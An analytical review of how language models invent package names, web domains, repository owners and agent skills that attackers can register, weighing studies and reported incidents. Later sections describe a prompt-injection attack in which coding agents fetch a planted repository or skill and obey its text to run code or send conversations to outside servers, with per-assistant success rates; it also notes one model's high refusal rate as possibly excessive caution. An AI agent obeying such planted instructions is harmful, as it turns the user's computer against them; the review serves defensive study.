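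Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. Raj and Sahu give the example of a popular image-processing package that is loaded with `import cv2` but installed with `pip install opencv-python`. Software that searches PyPI for `cv2` is using the wrong name, so it can count correct code as wrong.

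In the fourth version, Churilov used a published table that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. He stopped counting a name if it appeared only in import statements and the table linked it to a real package. He still treated a name as suspect if a model had used it in an install command even once, because that command would fetch whatever is registered under exactly that name.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, this correction removed 189 of the 1,394 package names counted as invented. Other corrections removed 107 more, including packages that were too new for the old lists and names that no registry would accept. The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth.

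Some errors of this kind probably remain, because the table covers only common packages. They would mainly raise the Python rates, since JavaScript programs normally load a package by its npm name. Churilov argues that confusion over import names does not cause the higher Python rates, because the difference remained after the correction. Since it misses rarer packages, the correction can't fully rule out that cause.

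Python's standard library causes a similar problem, because its modules come with the language and many are not on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports an average Python rate of 24.7%, which would have been 32.3% with these modules counted as inventions. Churilov also checked for them and found none among the names he suspected were invented.

Even when a model writes a correct import statement, the user can end up requesting the wrong package name. If the package that provides `cv2` isn't installed, Python reports that it can't find a module named `cv2`, and a beginner may respond by trying to install `cv2`, although the registry lists the package under a different name.

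### How declined prompts change the rate

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the table, but it can rank best of the five if the rate is instead calculated as the share of all prompts that led to an invented name. It declined 31.5% of the prompts, and this calculation counts every refusal as a success because a refusal contains no package names.

The last column below leaves out the declined prompts. It is calculated from Churilov's figures.

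| Model | Prompts declined | Invented, per 100 packages named | Answers with an invented name, per 100 prompts | The same, per 100 prompts not declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63 | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | **5.02** | **2.15** | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77 | 3.39 | 3.7 |

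GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package named and the lowest per prompt, and it ranks in the middle when declined prompts are excluded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks better per package than per prompt because it names more packages per answer than the other models, which lowers the share that are invented.

Churilov counts any answer without usable code as a refusal, including an empty reply or the word "none", so these refusals are not necessarily abstentions. The original study instructed models to reply "None" if a question needed no code, which is true of some Stack Overflow questions. The 31.5% may therefore include correct behaviour, excessive caution, and effects of the low reasoning setting that Churilov chose for this model to save money. The figures don't measure how many useful answers the model's users would have lost.

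Older estimates look much worse partly because they count answers rather than packages, and one invented package is enough for a whole answer to count. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 named at least one nonexistent package in reply to almost 30% of 457 questions. Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.76% of the Python packages GPT-3.5 named did not exist. The wording of the prompts also matters. Some prompts in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) ask for five libraries for a task, which encourages a model that can name only two real ones to invent the other three.

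### Names that all five models invent

In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. An attacker who registered such a name could reach only the people who used that model.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of his paper reported 127, but some of those were correct import names. The 104 names are under 5% of the distinct names in his data but make up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%.

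Models from four companies converged on the same wrong names, which seems unlikely if they were guessing at random. Churilov suggests that they learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. If he is right, retraining one company's model would not stop the others from producing these names. Models may also apply a naming convention too widely. Ember, a framework for building websites, delivers its modules inside one main package, but the models treated individual modules as separate packages.

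Of the shared names, 54 (about half) are one edit away from a registered package. This is less significant than it once was, because npm now has about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so almost any plausible name is close to a registered one.

An attacker could not register all of the 104 names. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to the Ember organisation, and the security company Socket judged that anyone could register the other 12 npm names. PyPI's security team reported that the registry's rules left 41 names from the earlier, longer list available, but did not identify them. An attacker could reach users of several AI products by uploading a single package under any available name.

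### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day he accidentally published it in his public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. He then used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Before checking the registries, he decided that his main comparison would be between the published names and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented.

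People had registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Across the whole dataset, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. These were 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group.

Publication had no detectable effect, but the study could have detected only a large one. Churilov calculates that groups of this size would have let him reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. In the main comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the registration rate runs from a drop of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, so the data are consistent with publication tripling a 1% rate.

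The list also attracted little attention. People downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and Churilov knows of one public duplicate. PyPI's rules appear to block many of the published names, which would keep registrations low even if attackers wanted the names. It is unclear whether the rules block as many of the names in the comparison group. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that researchers can safely publish such lists.

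Only one of the 25 registered packages was found to contain malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, one with a publisher's note saying that it reserved the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may come from attackers or from researchers protecting the name, and others from programmers who picked the same plausible name for a real project. Even one malicious registration matters for training methods that use the registry to decide which names are real.

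Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages. The registries had already removed these packages, 13 from npm and 10 from PyPI. In the npm cases, the registry replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, which prevents anyone else from taking the name.

A record of malware under a package name doesn't show that an attacker chose the name because models invent it, and some of these records don't reflect an attack at all. According to OpenSourceMalware, between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added from October 2024 to January 2025 to OSV, the database Churilov used, came from researchers seeking rewards for reporting security flaws.

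### Reported incidents

Articles about slopsquatting often list demonstrations by researchers alongside real attacks. To confirm that an invented name caused harm, an investigator would need to show that a model produced the name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that somebody installed it because of a model's suggestion.

In the best-known demonstration, Lanyado, a security researcher at Lasso Security, asked several models 2,500 programming questions. He noticed that they often gave the same wrong install command for a tool from the AI company Hugging Face, so he published a harmless package under the name in that command. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a short summary of Lanyado's post, that the package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

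Registries' own mirrors and security scanners download new packages automatically, so Lanyado also published a dummy package to estimate how many downloads came from them. On this basis, ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes the 30,000 downloads as authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and says it isn't clear whether generated code caused the downloads. Some people may have guessed the short name themselves. Durnas reports that Alibaba had included the wrong command in the instructions for one of its public projects, so others may have copied the name from there.

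In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido claimed an npm package name that combined the names of two real tools. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to a batch of 47 skills that a language model had written and someone had uploaded in October 2025, apparently without review. Other people copied the skills, and by January the name was in 237 repositories. Eriksen's package was empty and nobody was harmed, but after the automatic downloads of the first day, it still had one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills. That is plausible, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero, but download counts don't identify who made the requests.

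PhantomRaven is the case people most often present as a real attack using invented package names. Koi Security reported in October 2025 that someone had uploaded 126 npm packages, which together had more than 86,000 downloads. The packages looked harmless, but during installation they fetched more code from a server outside npm, and that code collected information about the user's computer. Koi Security says that the names exploit hallucinations and that victims installed the packages on the advice of AI assistants, but it shows no model output to support either claim. It did find other projects that depended on the packages, which proves that people used them but not why.

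Many of the names were real package names with the usual prefix missing. Either a model or a person might shorten a name this way. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) report finding 88 more packages from the same campaign. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they describe some of the names as a bet that developers would leave out the prefix when typing.

In later updates to their account, Misal and Raj write that the person behind the packages contacted them, claimed to be a researcher without malicious intent, and said the data was meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable. By then the code that collected the data was gone. Misal and Raj also write that no passwords or access keys appear to have left the affected computers, although Koi Security had described the packages as stealing them. The code was identical in every wave apart from the server's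 address, so the same is probably true of the first wave. Misal and Raj still object to the methods, because the packages gathered far more data than a test needs and gave users no hint that a test was under way.

Durnas, who also works at Aikido, is more cautious than most. Asked whether slopsquatting attacks are happening, she answers "We think so" and adds that nobody can prove what the attackers intended. Her example of a malicious package is on Koi Security's list, so it is part of PhantomRaven, not a separate case.

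| Case | A model produced the name first | Content of the package | Install traced to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado's test, 2024 | Yes | Harmless | No, though likely for some downloads |
| Eriksen's test, 2026 | Almost certainly | Empty | Inferred from download counts |
| PhantomRaven, 2025–26 | Not shown | Collected users' data | Claimed without evidence |
| Removed npm package in Churilov's study, 2026 | Yes | Malware | No |

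None of these cases confirms harm from a hallucinated name. The npm package in Churilov's study comes closest, because models had invented its name before someone used it for malware. But there is no record of anyone installing it because a model suggested it, and whoever registered it may have found the name another way.

A successful attack could easily go unrecognised. The install command looks the same whether a person or a model came up with the name, and a victim who discovers the malware months later may no longer have the conversation in which the model suggested the package.

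## Invented web addresses that attackers register

Models also invent web addresses, and this puts even people who never install software packages at risk. In June 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, a large study of the problem. The company sells filters that block malicious domains. The study gives good evidence that models repeatedly invent domains resembling those of real brands, but much weaker evidence that attackers use models to find such names.

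### Which addresses an outsider can claim

In the address `https://billing.example.com/invoices`, the registrable domain is `example.com`, `billing` is a subdomain, and `/invoices` is the path, which tells the server what page to send. *ClaimMirage* (2026) explains that whoever registers a domain can normally create its subdomains. If a model invents a subdomain or a path on a bank's real domain, the user gets an error, and nobody outside the bank can put a page there. But if the model invents the whole domain, anyone can register it and add whatever subdomains and paths the model tends to write.

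Shared platforms are an exception. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, the path in an address begins with an account name, and an outsider can register a name that isn't in use, as Li and Gao point out in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025).

### Prompts designed to produce inventions

Unit 42 chose 913 brands in fields such as finance, healthcare, government and gambling. It used a program to research each brand's real products and portals, then write a total of 685,339 realistic prompts that exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. The researchers gave these prompts to two unnamed small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5.

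The replies contained 2.1 million different web addresses (URLs). About 37% did not resolve, meaning a lookup found no server. Threat-intelligence systems flagged another 13,229, or 0.6%, as malicious.

The 37% doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get an invented address. The prompts were meant to provoke inventions, and the researchers ignored replies that contained no address or said "I don't know". They also counted each different address only once. If nine out of ten users get the same correct address and the tenth gets an invented one, half of the different addresses are invented, although only 10% of the users received one.

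As in the Quibbex example, lowering the temperature did not solve the problem. The share of URLs that didn't resolve was 34.6% at a temperature of 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. Unit 42 considers a domain most valuable to attackers if it appears even at the lowest temperature and both models produce it.

Unit 42 describes the 13,229 malicious URLs as hallucinated, but the models may have copied many of them from their training data. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) had a model write ordinary programming requests based on the content of known scam sites. When they gave these requests to four models without search, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious URL. They also describe a man who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after running code from ChatGPT. The code sent his cryptocurrency wallet's key to a scam site whose operators had promoted it in fake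 documentation on popular developer platforms. The site's address was real, and the model had probably learned it from such pages.

### Two counts that don't agree

Unit 42 sorted the 809,455 URLs that did not resolve into three groups:

| What the model invented | Share | Who can create it |
|---|---|---|
| A path on a registered domain | 49.7% | The domain's owner |
| A subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
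| The whole domain | 10.8% | Anyone |

The last group contains about 87,630 URLs, or 4% of the URLs in the study. Each URL has only one registrable domain, so this group can contain at most about 87,630 domains. But Unit 42 reports about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register, which it found by extracting the registrable domain from every URL that did not resolve and keeping the unregistered ones. The other two groups contain only registered domains by definition, so at least 160,000 domains are unexplained.

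The labels may describe the form of a URL rather than which part is unregistered. A URL with a subdomain would then count as an invented subdomain even if nobody owned the domain itself. In both cases that Unit 42 describes in detail, the models wrote subdomains of an unregistered domain. A wrong path also can't stop a URL from resolving, because the lookup uses only the domain and subdomain. On a working site, it normally leads to a "404 not found" page.

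If this explanation is right, the 250,000 figure may be accurate and the 10.8% far too low. Alternatively, the 250,000 may include domains that already have owners. The published figures don't show which is true, so the number of domains an attacker could buy may be below 90,000 or close to 250,000.

### A domain registered 23 days later

On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system produced 13 URLs on a domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service. Both models produced the domain, and it appeared at all three temperatures. Nobody owned it, so the researchers put it on a watchlist.

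On 31 March, someone registered the domain and published a copy of the marketplace. The copy collected victims' card details and identity documents, and its operators could also use a control panel to obtain the one-time passwords that banks send to confirm a payment. Unit 42 detected the registration the same day.

The attacker's files included a project folder from an AI coding assistant. According to Unit 42, session logs show that the attacker used the assistant to copy the real shop and write the server software. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the domain through "the same mechanism" as its own system, but it cites no log in which the assistant suggested the domain. The attacker could have used the assistant to build the site and chosen the domain without it.

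### Why a new domain passes reputation filters

Many filters judge a domain by its history. Blocklists contain domains that people have already reported, and reputation scores build up as security companies observe a domain's activity. A newly registered domain has no reports and no score. Unit 42 saw attackers publish malicious content within hours of registering a domain. Attackers can delay detection further by showing a harmless page to automated scanners and the phishing page to people.

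This helps any phisher who buys a new domain, whether or not a model invented the name. Phishers usually have to attract victims with emails or advertisements, which filters can catch and recipients can report. If a model invented the name, an assistant might give victims the link instead, so there would be no such message to filter or report.

A filter that treats a recent registration date as a warning sign will also block legitimate new sites. In a separate article about domains with AI-related names, Unit 42 writes that Palo Alto Networks detects more than 200,000 newly registered domains a day.

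### What a match with the watchlist shows

Unit 42 describes six malicious domains that its models also produced:

| Organisation imitated | When someone registered the domain | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Postal marketplace | 23 days after the models produced it | |
| Postal delivery service | 51 days after | |
| Betting company | 45 days after | Same buyer as the next domain |
| Competing betting company | 40 days after | Registered within 18 minutes of the previous one |
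| Regional European bank | 35 days after | The domain had been registered before |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | |

Phishers used names like these long before chatbots existed. They often combine a brand with other words, which is called combosquatting. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) describes attackers choosing domains with fitting keywords to make them look plausible. The domains in the table attach words such as "login", "app" and "business" to a brand. A phisher could easily think of these without a model, and a model could produce them because real companies use similar names.

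Someone registered the Emirati bank's domain on 1 April 2025 to steal login details from corporate IT staff, and Unit 42's models produced it about 11 months later. Unit 42 presents this as proof that models predictably invent the same names. It equally suggests that phishers and models can arrive at the same name independently, which could also explain the other matches.

This case also contradicts Unit 42's statement that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, since one of the models came out in June 2025. The domain may still have been absent from the models' training data, which usually end months before release. The European bank's domain had been registered before, so the models may have reproduced that name from their training data instead of inventing it.

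Unit 42 does not say how many of the watchlist domains people registered, which one would need to know to judge whether the matches are coincidences. Suppose the list contained 250,000 names and each had a 1 in 50,000 chance that a phisher would pick it during the study. Chance would then produce five matches on average, even if no phisher had consulted a model. GBHackers' *Threat Actors Register Over 26,000 Domains Imitating Brands to Deceive Users* (2025) reports 26,328 new domains for text-message phishing in March 2025 alone, so a few coincidences would not be surprising.

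A fair test would also need a comparison list, such as the same brands combined with common words in ways the models did not produce. If phishers registered names from the models' list much more often than names from the comparison list, this would suggest they were using models to find names. Churilov's study of package names included a comparison group.

If a model sends a user to a phishing site, the harm to the user is the same wherever the phisher got the name. The watchlist may also help defenders predict phishing domains, even if phishers never consult a model. But Unit 42 does not report that anyone reached any of the six sites through a model.

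Others have nevertheless treated the study as evidence of harm from hallucination. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the case as harm that has already happened, on the grounds that criminals built and used phishing kits. The entry is marked as AI-generated and presents the link between the phishing and the hallucinations as established.

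### Invented links in ordinary use

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes an earlier test by Netcraft, another security vendor. Netcraft's researchers used simple questions a customer might ask to find out where models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family would send people to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. The models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands.

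Rashid writes that the model gave the correct address two-thirds of the time, but the test counted each domain once, no matter how many replies included it. Parked domains already have owners, so an attacker could have registered only some of the 28 domains.

Li and Gao asked four older, mostly small models programming questions based on Stack Overflow posts, then checked with a domain seller which domains in the answers were available. Depending on the model, between 1.67% and 3.35% of the domains were invented or had lapsed and were available to buy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 0.32% with the original questions and 4.58% when they explicitly asked for a package. More than 10% of the linked files were missing from working domains, but an outsider can't exploit those links by registering a domain.

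Search can reduce the number of invented addresses because the assistant can copy addresses from the results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2025 medical study in which models without web access gave valid links only 40–70% of the time.

Two companies that sell search-marketing tools have measured how often links in assistants' answers lead to a "404 not found" page. In *New Study*, Law (2025) found that 2.38% of the URLs ChatGPT cited led to such a page, compared with 0.84% of those in Google's top 20 results. In *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*, Deda (2025) found rates of 1.22% for ChatGPT and 0.65% for ordinary Google results. Some of these pages had existed and later disappeared.

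These figures are little help in counting domains that an attacker could buy, because a 404 message comes from a working server. An unregistered domain has no server, so it returns no status code. In Deda's test, about 0.16% of ChatGPT's 145,463 URLs returned none of the listed codes, so at most roughly 230 could be on unregistered domains, unless she counted failed connections as server errors. Even then, the maximum would be only about 0.3%. The test used ordinary search questions, and the result suggests that unregistered domains were rare in ChatGPT's cited links by late 2025.

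People follow invented links. Deda reports that ChatGPT sent visitors to about 70 missing pages on her company's site over three months in 2025. Most of these addresses got one to three visits, but some got more than 20. Other websites had linked to about 20 of the missing pages, so an invented address can spread beyond the conversation where it first appeared.

More recently, Rao and colleagues independently measured hallucinated links in systems with search. They classed a link as hallucinated if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy. Across ten systems, 3.0% to 13.3% of links met this definition. Because the archive is incomplete, some of these pages may once have existed.

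Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Together they hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so systems that search more don't necessarily invent more links. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend patterns from the addresses of pages it has read, though they could not check this. They did not separate invented domains from invented paths, and the systems they tested are now at least a year old.

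An assistant that searches the web can also link to a real phishing page, without inventing an address. When Netcraft asked the search engine Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the first link led to an imitation built with Google's free website service. The page was on a long-established domain, so a filter that looks only for new domains would have missed it.

### Whether the weakness is "inherently unpatchable"

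Unit 42 calls the weakness "inherently unpatchable" because models learn naming patterns from human text. CircleID repeats the argument and adds that no technique has eliminated hallucination in any deployed model.

A model that writes addresses from memory will probably always invent some, but the product around it doesn't have to show them to users. Even without such protection, the rate of invention can vary considerably between models. When Unit 42 gave two models the same prompts, 44.6% of the URLs from one did not resolve, compared with 27.5% from the other.

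Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links, so that the models could replace broken ones before answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the links, mostly because working sites blocked automated visits. The smaller GPT-5-nano often suggested the same links again despite the tool's warnings, and 7.5% of its final links were still not live.

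Rao and colleagues also propose allowing a system to cite only pages it has visited. If developers enforced this rule outside the model, the system could cite an invented address only after opening it.

A link checker, like a registry lookup, stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. It would have reported the link to the imitation postal marketplace as broken on 30 March and could have reported it as working the next day.

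## Agents that act on invented repositories and skills

Suppose a programmer hears about a new project and tells a coding agent to download `zorb+sync`. On GitHub, a project's files are in a repository whose address gives the owner's account name followed by the project's name. The user has given only the second part, so the agent must supply the first. (The plus signs again keep anyone from registering the made-up names.)

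Users want the model to fill this gap. People remember what a project is called, but the owner is often a programmer whose account name has nothing to do with it. If the model learned in training that `zorb+sync` belongs to `tallow+finch`, it completes the address and saves the user a search. If it never learned this, it can complete the address in the same way with a plausible but wrong owner, such as `sync+labs`, which is a hallucination. If no `sync+labs` account exists, an attacker can create it, add a repository called `zorb+sync` and wait for agents to download it.

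### Why new projects are the weak point

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often models get a repository's owner wrong. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without search, for the command to download each of 15 repositories, and repeated each request 100 times. Five were famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and the other ten were 2025 projects from GitHub's public trending list.

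The models gave the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers about the old projects and 92.4% of answers about the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since a model can't have learned the owner of a project that appeared after its data ended. This helps an attacker, because a trending project is new to the models and in demand among users. But the two groups also differ in popularity. The old projects had at least 184,000 stars each (GitHub's version of likes), and the recent ones had about 51,000 at most, so models might also do badly on an obscure project from 2016.

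Guessing a project's owner sometimes works. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right owner in 77% of its answers about one of the recent projects, a speech model from a research group that gives many of its models names with the same ending. It may have seen the project in training, or it may have inferred the owner from the name, which is the same kind of guess that produces wrong owners for other projects.

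The share of requests that an attacker could intercept is lower than the 92%, because many of the wrong addresses used an account that already belonged to somebody else, and a few contained a placeholder such as "username". In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the owner was an account name that nobody had registered. This share ranged from 2.8% to 58%, depending on the project.

As with package names, models from different companies sometimes invent the same address. For two of the ten recent projects, all six models produced the same unclaimed address, and one of these addresses made up about 35% of the answers about its project. But most invented addresses came from only one model. Of 1,616 distinct addresses, only 18 were both unclaimed and produced by two or more models.

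### What the agents that searched did differently

An agent can avoid guessing by looking up the project first. Spira and colleagues tested this in Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can use models from several companies. These are the results for three models and five recent projects, with the request worded in several ways:

| | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
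| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

This was not a controlled comparison, because the models chose when to search. The wording of the request also changed how often they searched, and they made more errors when they searched less. No wording was safe with every model. When told directly to download one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and was always wrong. When asked to write out the command instead, it searched in 80% of runs and was wrong in 20%. Gemini 3 Flash did nearly the opposite, searching in about 95% of runs when told to download the project and 10% when asked to write the command.

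The application also matters. Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of its runs on the recent projects, and all of its correct addresses came from those runs. It gave an address with an unclaimed owner in 26% of all runs, always without searching.

Searching did not help much when two projects shared a name. None of these runs included a planted repository, so they don't show whether an agent would choose the original over an attacker's copy if both appeared in the search results.

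### Fetching a planted project and obeying it

Downloading a repository does not by itself harm the user, so the attack in this study relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it reads as data. A coding agent often reads a project's documentation to learn how to set it up, and it can run commands on the user's computer. An attacker who controls the documentation can therefore try to direct the agent.

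The attack has two steps, and an assistant can fail to complete either. Spira and colleagues tested six coding assistants on one trending project outside the set of 15, and three personal assistants on skills. The planted text was meant to make the agent run harmful code in some tests and misuse its own tools in others, for example by sending the conversation to an outside server.

| Assistant and model | Aim | Fetched | Then obeyed | Overall |
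|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repositories** | | | | |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Run code | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse tools | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Run code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Run code | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Misuse tools | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Run code | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
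| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Run code | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Run code | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| **Skills** | | | | |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Run code | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Misuse tools | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | Either | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

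The last row combines six tests with identical results. Spira and colleagues give Cline's second figure as 9 of 20, but Cline's overall rate of 45% implies that it obeyed in 9 of the 11 trials in which it had fetched the project.

For skills, the researchers calculated the overall rate from two separate tests rather than from complete attacks. They measured how often an assistant installed a harmless copy under the invented name, then altered the skill on their own computer and measured how often the assistant obeyed it, and multiplied the two rates. For repositories, they write in one place that the public repository briefly held the attack text and in another that they altered only downloaded copies, so it is unclear whether those trials ran from start to finish without a break.

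The samples are also small. Seven successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 59%, and ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a rate as low as about 70%. The table is good evidence that the attack can work on all nine assistants, but weak evidence about which is safest.

Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the planted text immediately after the download. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat usually read it only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model in the skill tests that fully inspected the scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused, which explains its four out of ten.

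### Skills that a model renames or invents

A skill is a small bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to perform a task. Users of OpenClaw and related assistants can get skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a display name and a separate identifier that the installer uses, and the two can differ a lot. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

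Spira and colleagues tested this with 14 skills on OpenClaw, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 127 of 140 trials (91%), the assistant chose an identifier that did not belong to any skill. The researchers had picked skills whose names were easy to get wrong, so this rate does not apply to the whole marketplace. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub. In 40 trials across four models, no model installed that skill correctly, and 38 trials produced the same unclaimed identifier.

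In that case, the models dropped a word from the skill's name. Spira and colleagues trace this to ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats the word so often that the models seem to treat it as filler. Without the guide, none of the models they tested made that mistake, though some invented other sources for the skill. So the text an application supplies can affect which names a model invents.

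In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a less specific request, in which the user describes a need and asks which skill would meet it. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 systems (four standalone models and eight agents). A third of the prompts came from questions on developer forums. They built the rest from descriptions of popular skills, so each of those had a right answer. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from both their index of skill registries and GitHub.

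Each system invented between 6.5% and 62.0% of the names it gave. The average was 29.4% for the prompts built from real skills and 43.1% for the forum questions, many of which no skill could answer.

As in Unit 42's study of web addresses, these rates count each distinct name once and leave out prompts that produced no name, so they are not the chance that a user gets an invented name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much this matters:

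| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompts with no name given | Distinct real names | Distinct invented names | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 26.6% | 2,970 | 2,982 | 49.4% |
| In Claude Code | 90.9% | 153 | 81 | 34.6% |

The share of invented names was somewhat lower in Claude Code, but most of the protection came from giving far fewer names of any kind. The number of invented names fell by 97%, and the number of real names fell by 95%.

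The study's totals also conflict. The counts of invented names for the 12 systems add up to 18,338, but Yuan and colleagues report only 5,669 different names overall, of which 410 came from more than one system. Even if each of the 12 systems had produced all 410, the sum could not exceed 10,179. The per-system counts may include names that a later check found to be real, in which case the rates are too high.

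Most of the systems could search the web and were prompted to do so if unsure, but searching worked much less well for skills than for repositories. A search for a named project usually leads to its page, which shows the owner. If a model proposes a skill called `log+reader`, a search for those words finds many pages about reading log files. These pages make the name look sensible but don't show that the skill exists.

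Recency also affects these results. Anthropic published the Agent Skills standard in December 2025, after the training data of most of these models ended. Claude Opus 4.7, whose data runs to January 2026, still invented 36.7% of its distinct names without search. But it had only a month of exposure to the standard, so its result is weak evidence of how a model with several years of skills in its training data would do.

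### How many names an attacker would need

To test whether the systems repeat their inventions, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven of the systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name for a prompt, its most frequent invention appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. The open models averaged only 1.5 to 2.0 runs. The 500 most common invented names accounted for 57% of all hallucinated recommendations in this experiment.

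An attacker could not count on the same coverage among real users. The researchers used the same 500 prompts to choose the 500 names and to measure their coverage, so a name that recurred on a single prompt could count up to ten times per system. Real users ask far more varied questions. In the full set of 15,000 prompts, the 410 shared names made up only 15.3% of the recorded inventions, and most of the other names appeared in only one system. A list of a few hundred names would probably work best against a popular request that many people word in similar ways.

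In a harmless demonstration, Yuan and colleagues published a placeholder skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code kept inventing. Claude Code then recommended the name again and installed the skill when they told it to.

### When no person reads the name

An agent can write the address, download the files, read them and run a command before anyone sees the invented name. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) notes that, by default, coding agents ask for permission before running commands, but users can turn this off.

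Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent for a trending project. In 27% of cases the agent gives a previously unclaimed owner name, and a third of those names match the one account the attacker has registered, so the agent downloads the attacker's project 90 times. If the agent obeys the planted text half the time, the attacker controls 45 computers. If each user had to approve the address first and two-thirds of them noticed the wrong owner, the number would fall to 15. Apart from the 27%, these figures are made up, and two-thirds may be optimistic, because users who left out the owner probably didn't know it.

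An agent that acts without pausing can also be attacked without malicious code. The security vendor Ox Security reports that 26% of the skills it flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or similar manipulation, while none ran code on installation (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*). A scanner that checks only for harmful code would miss such instructions.

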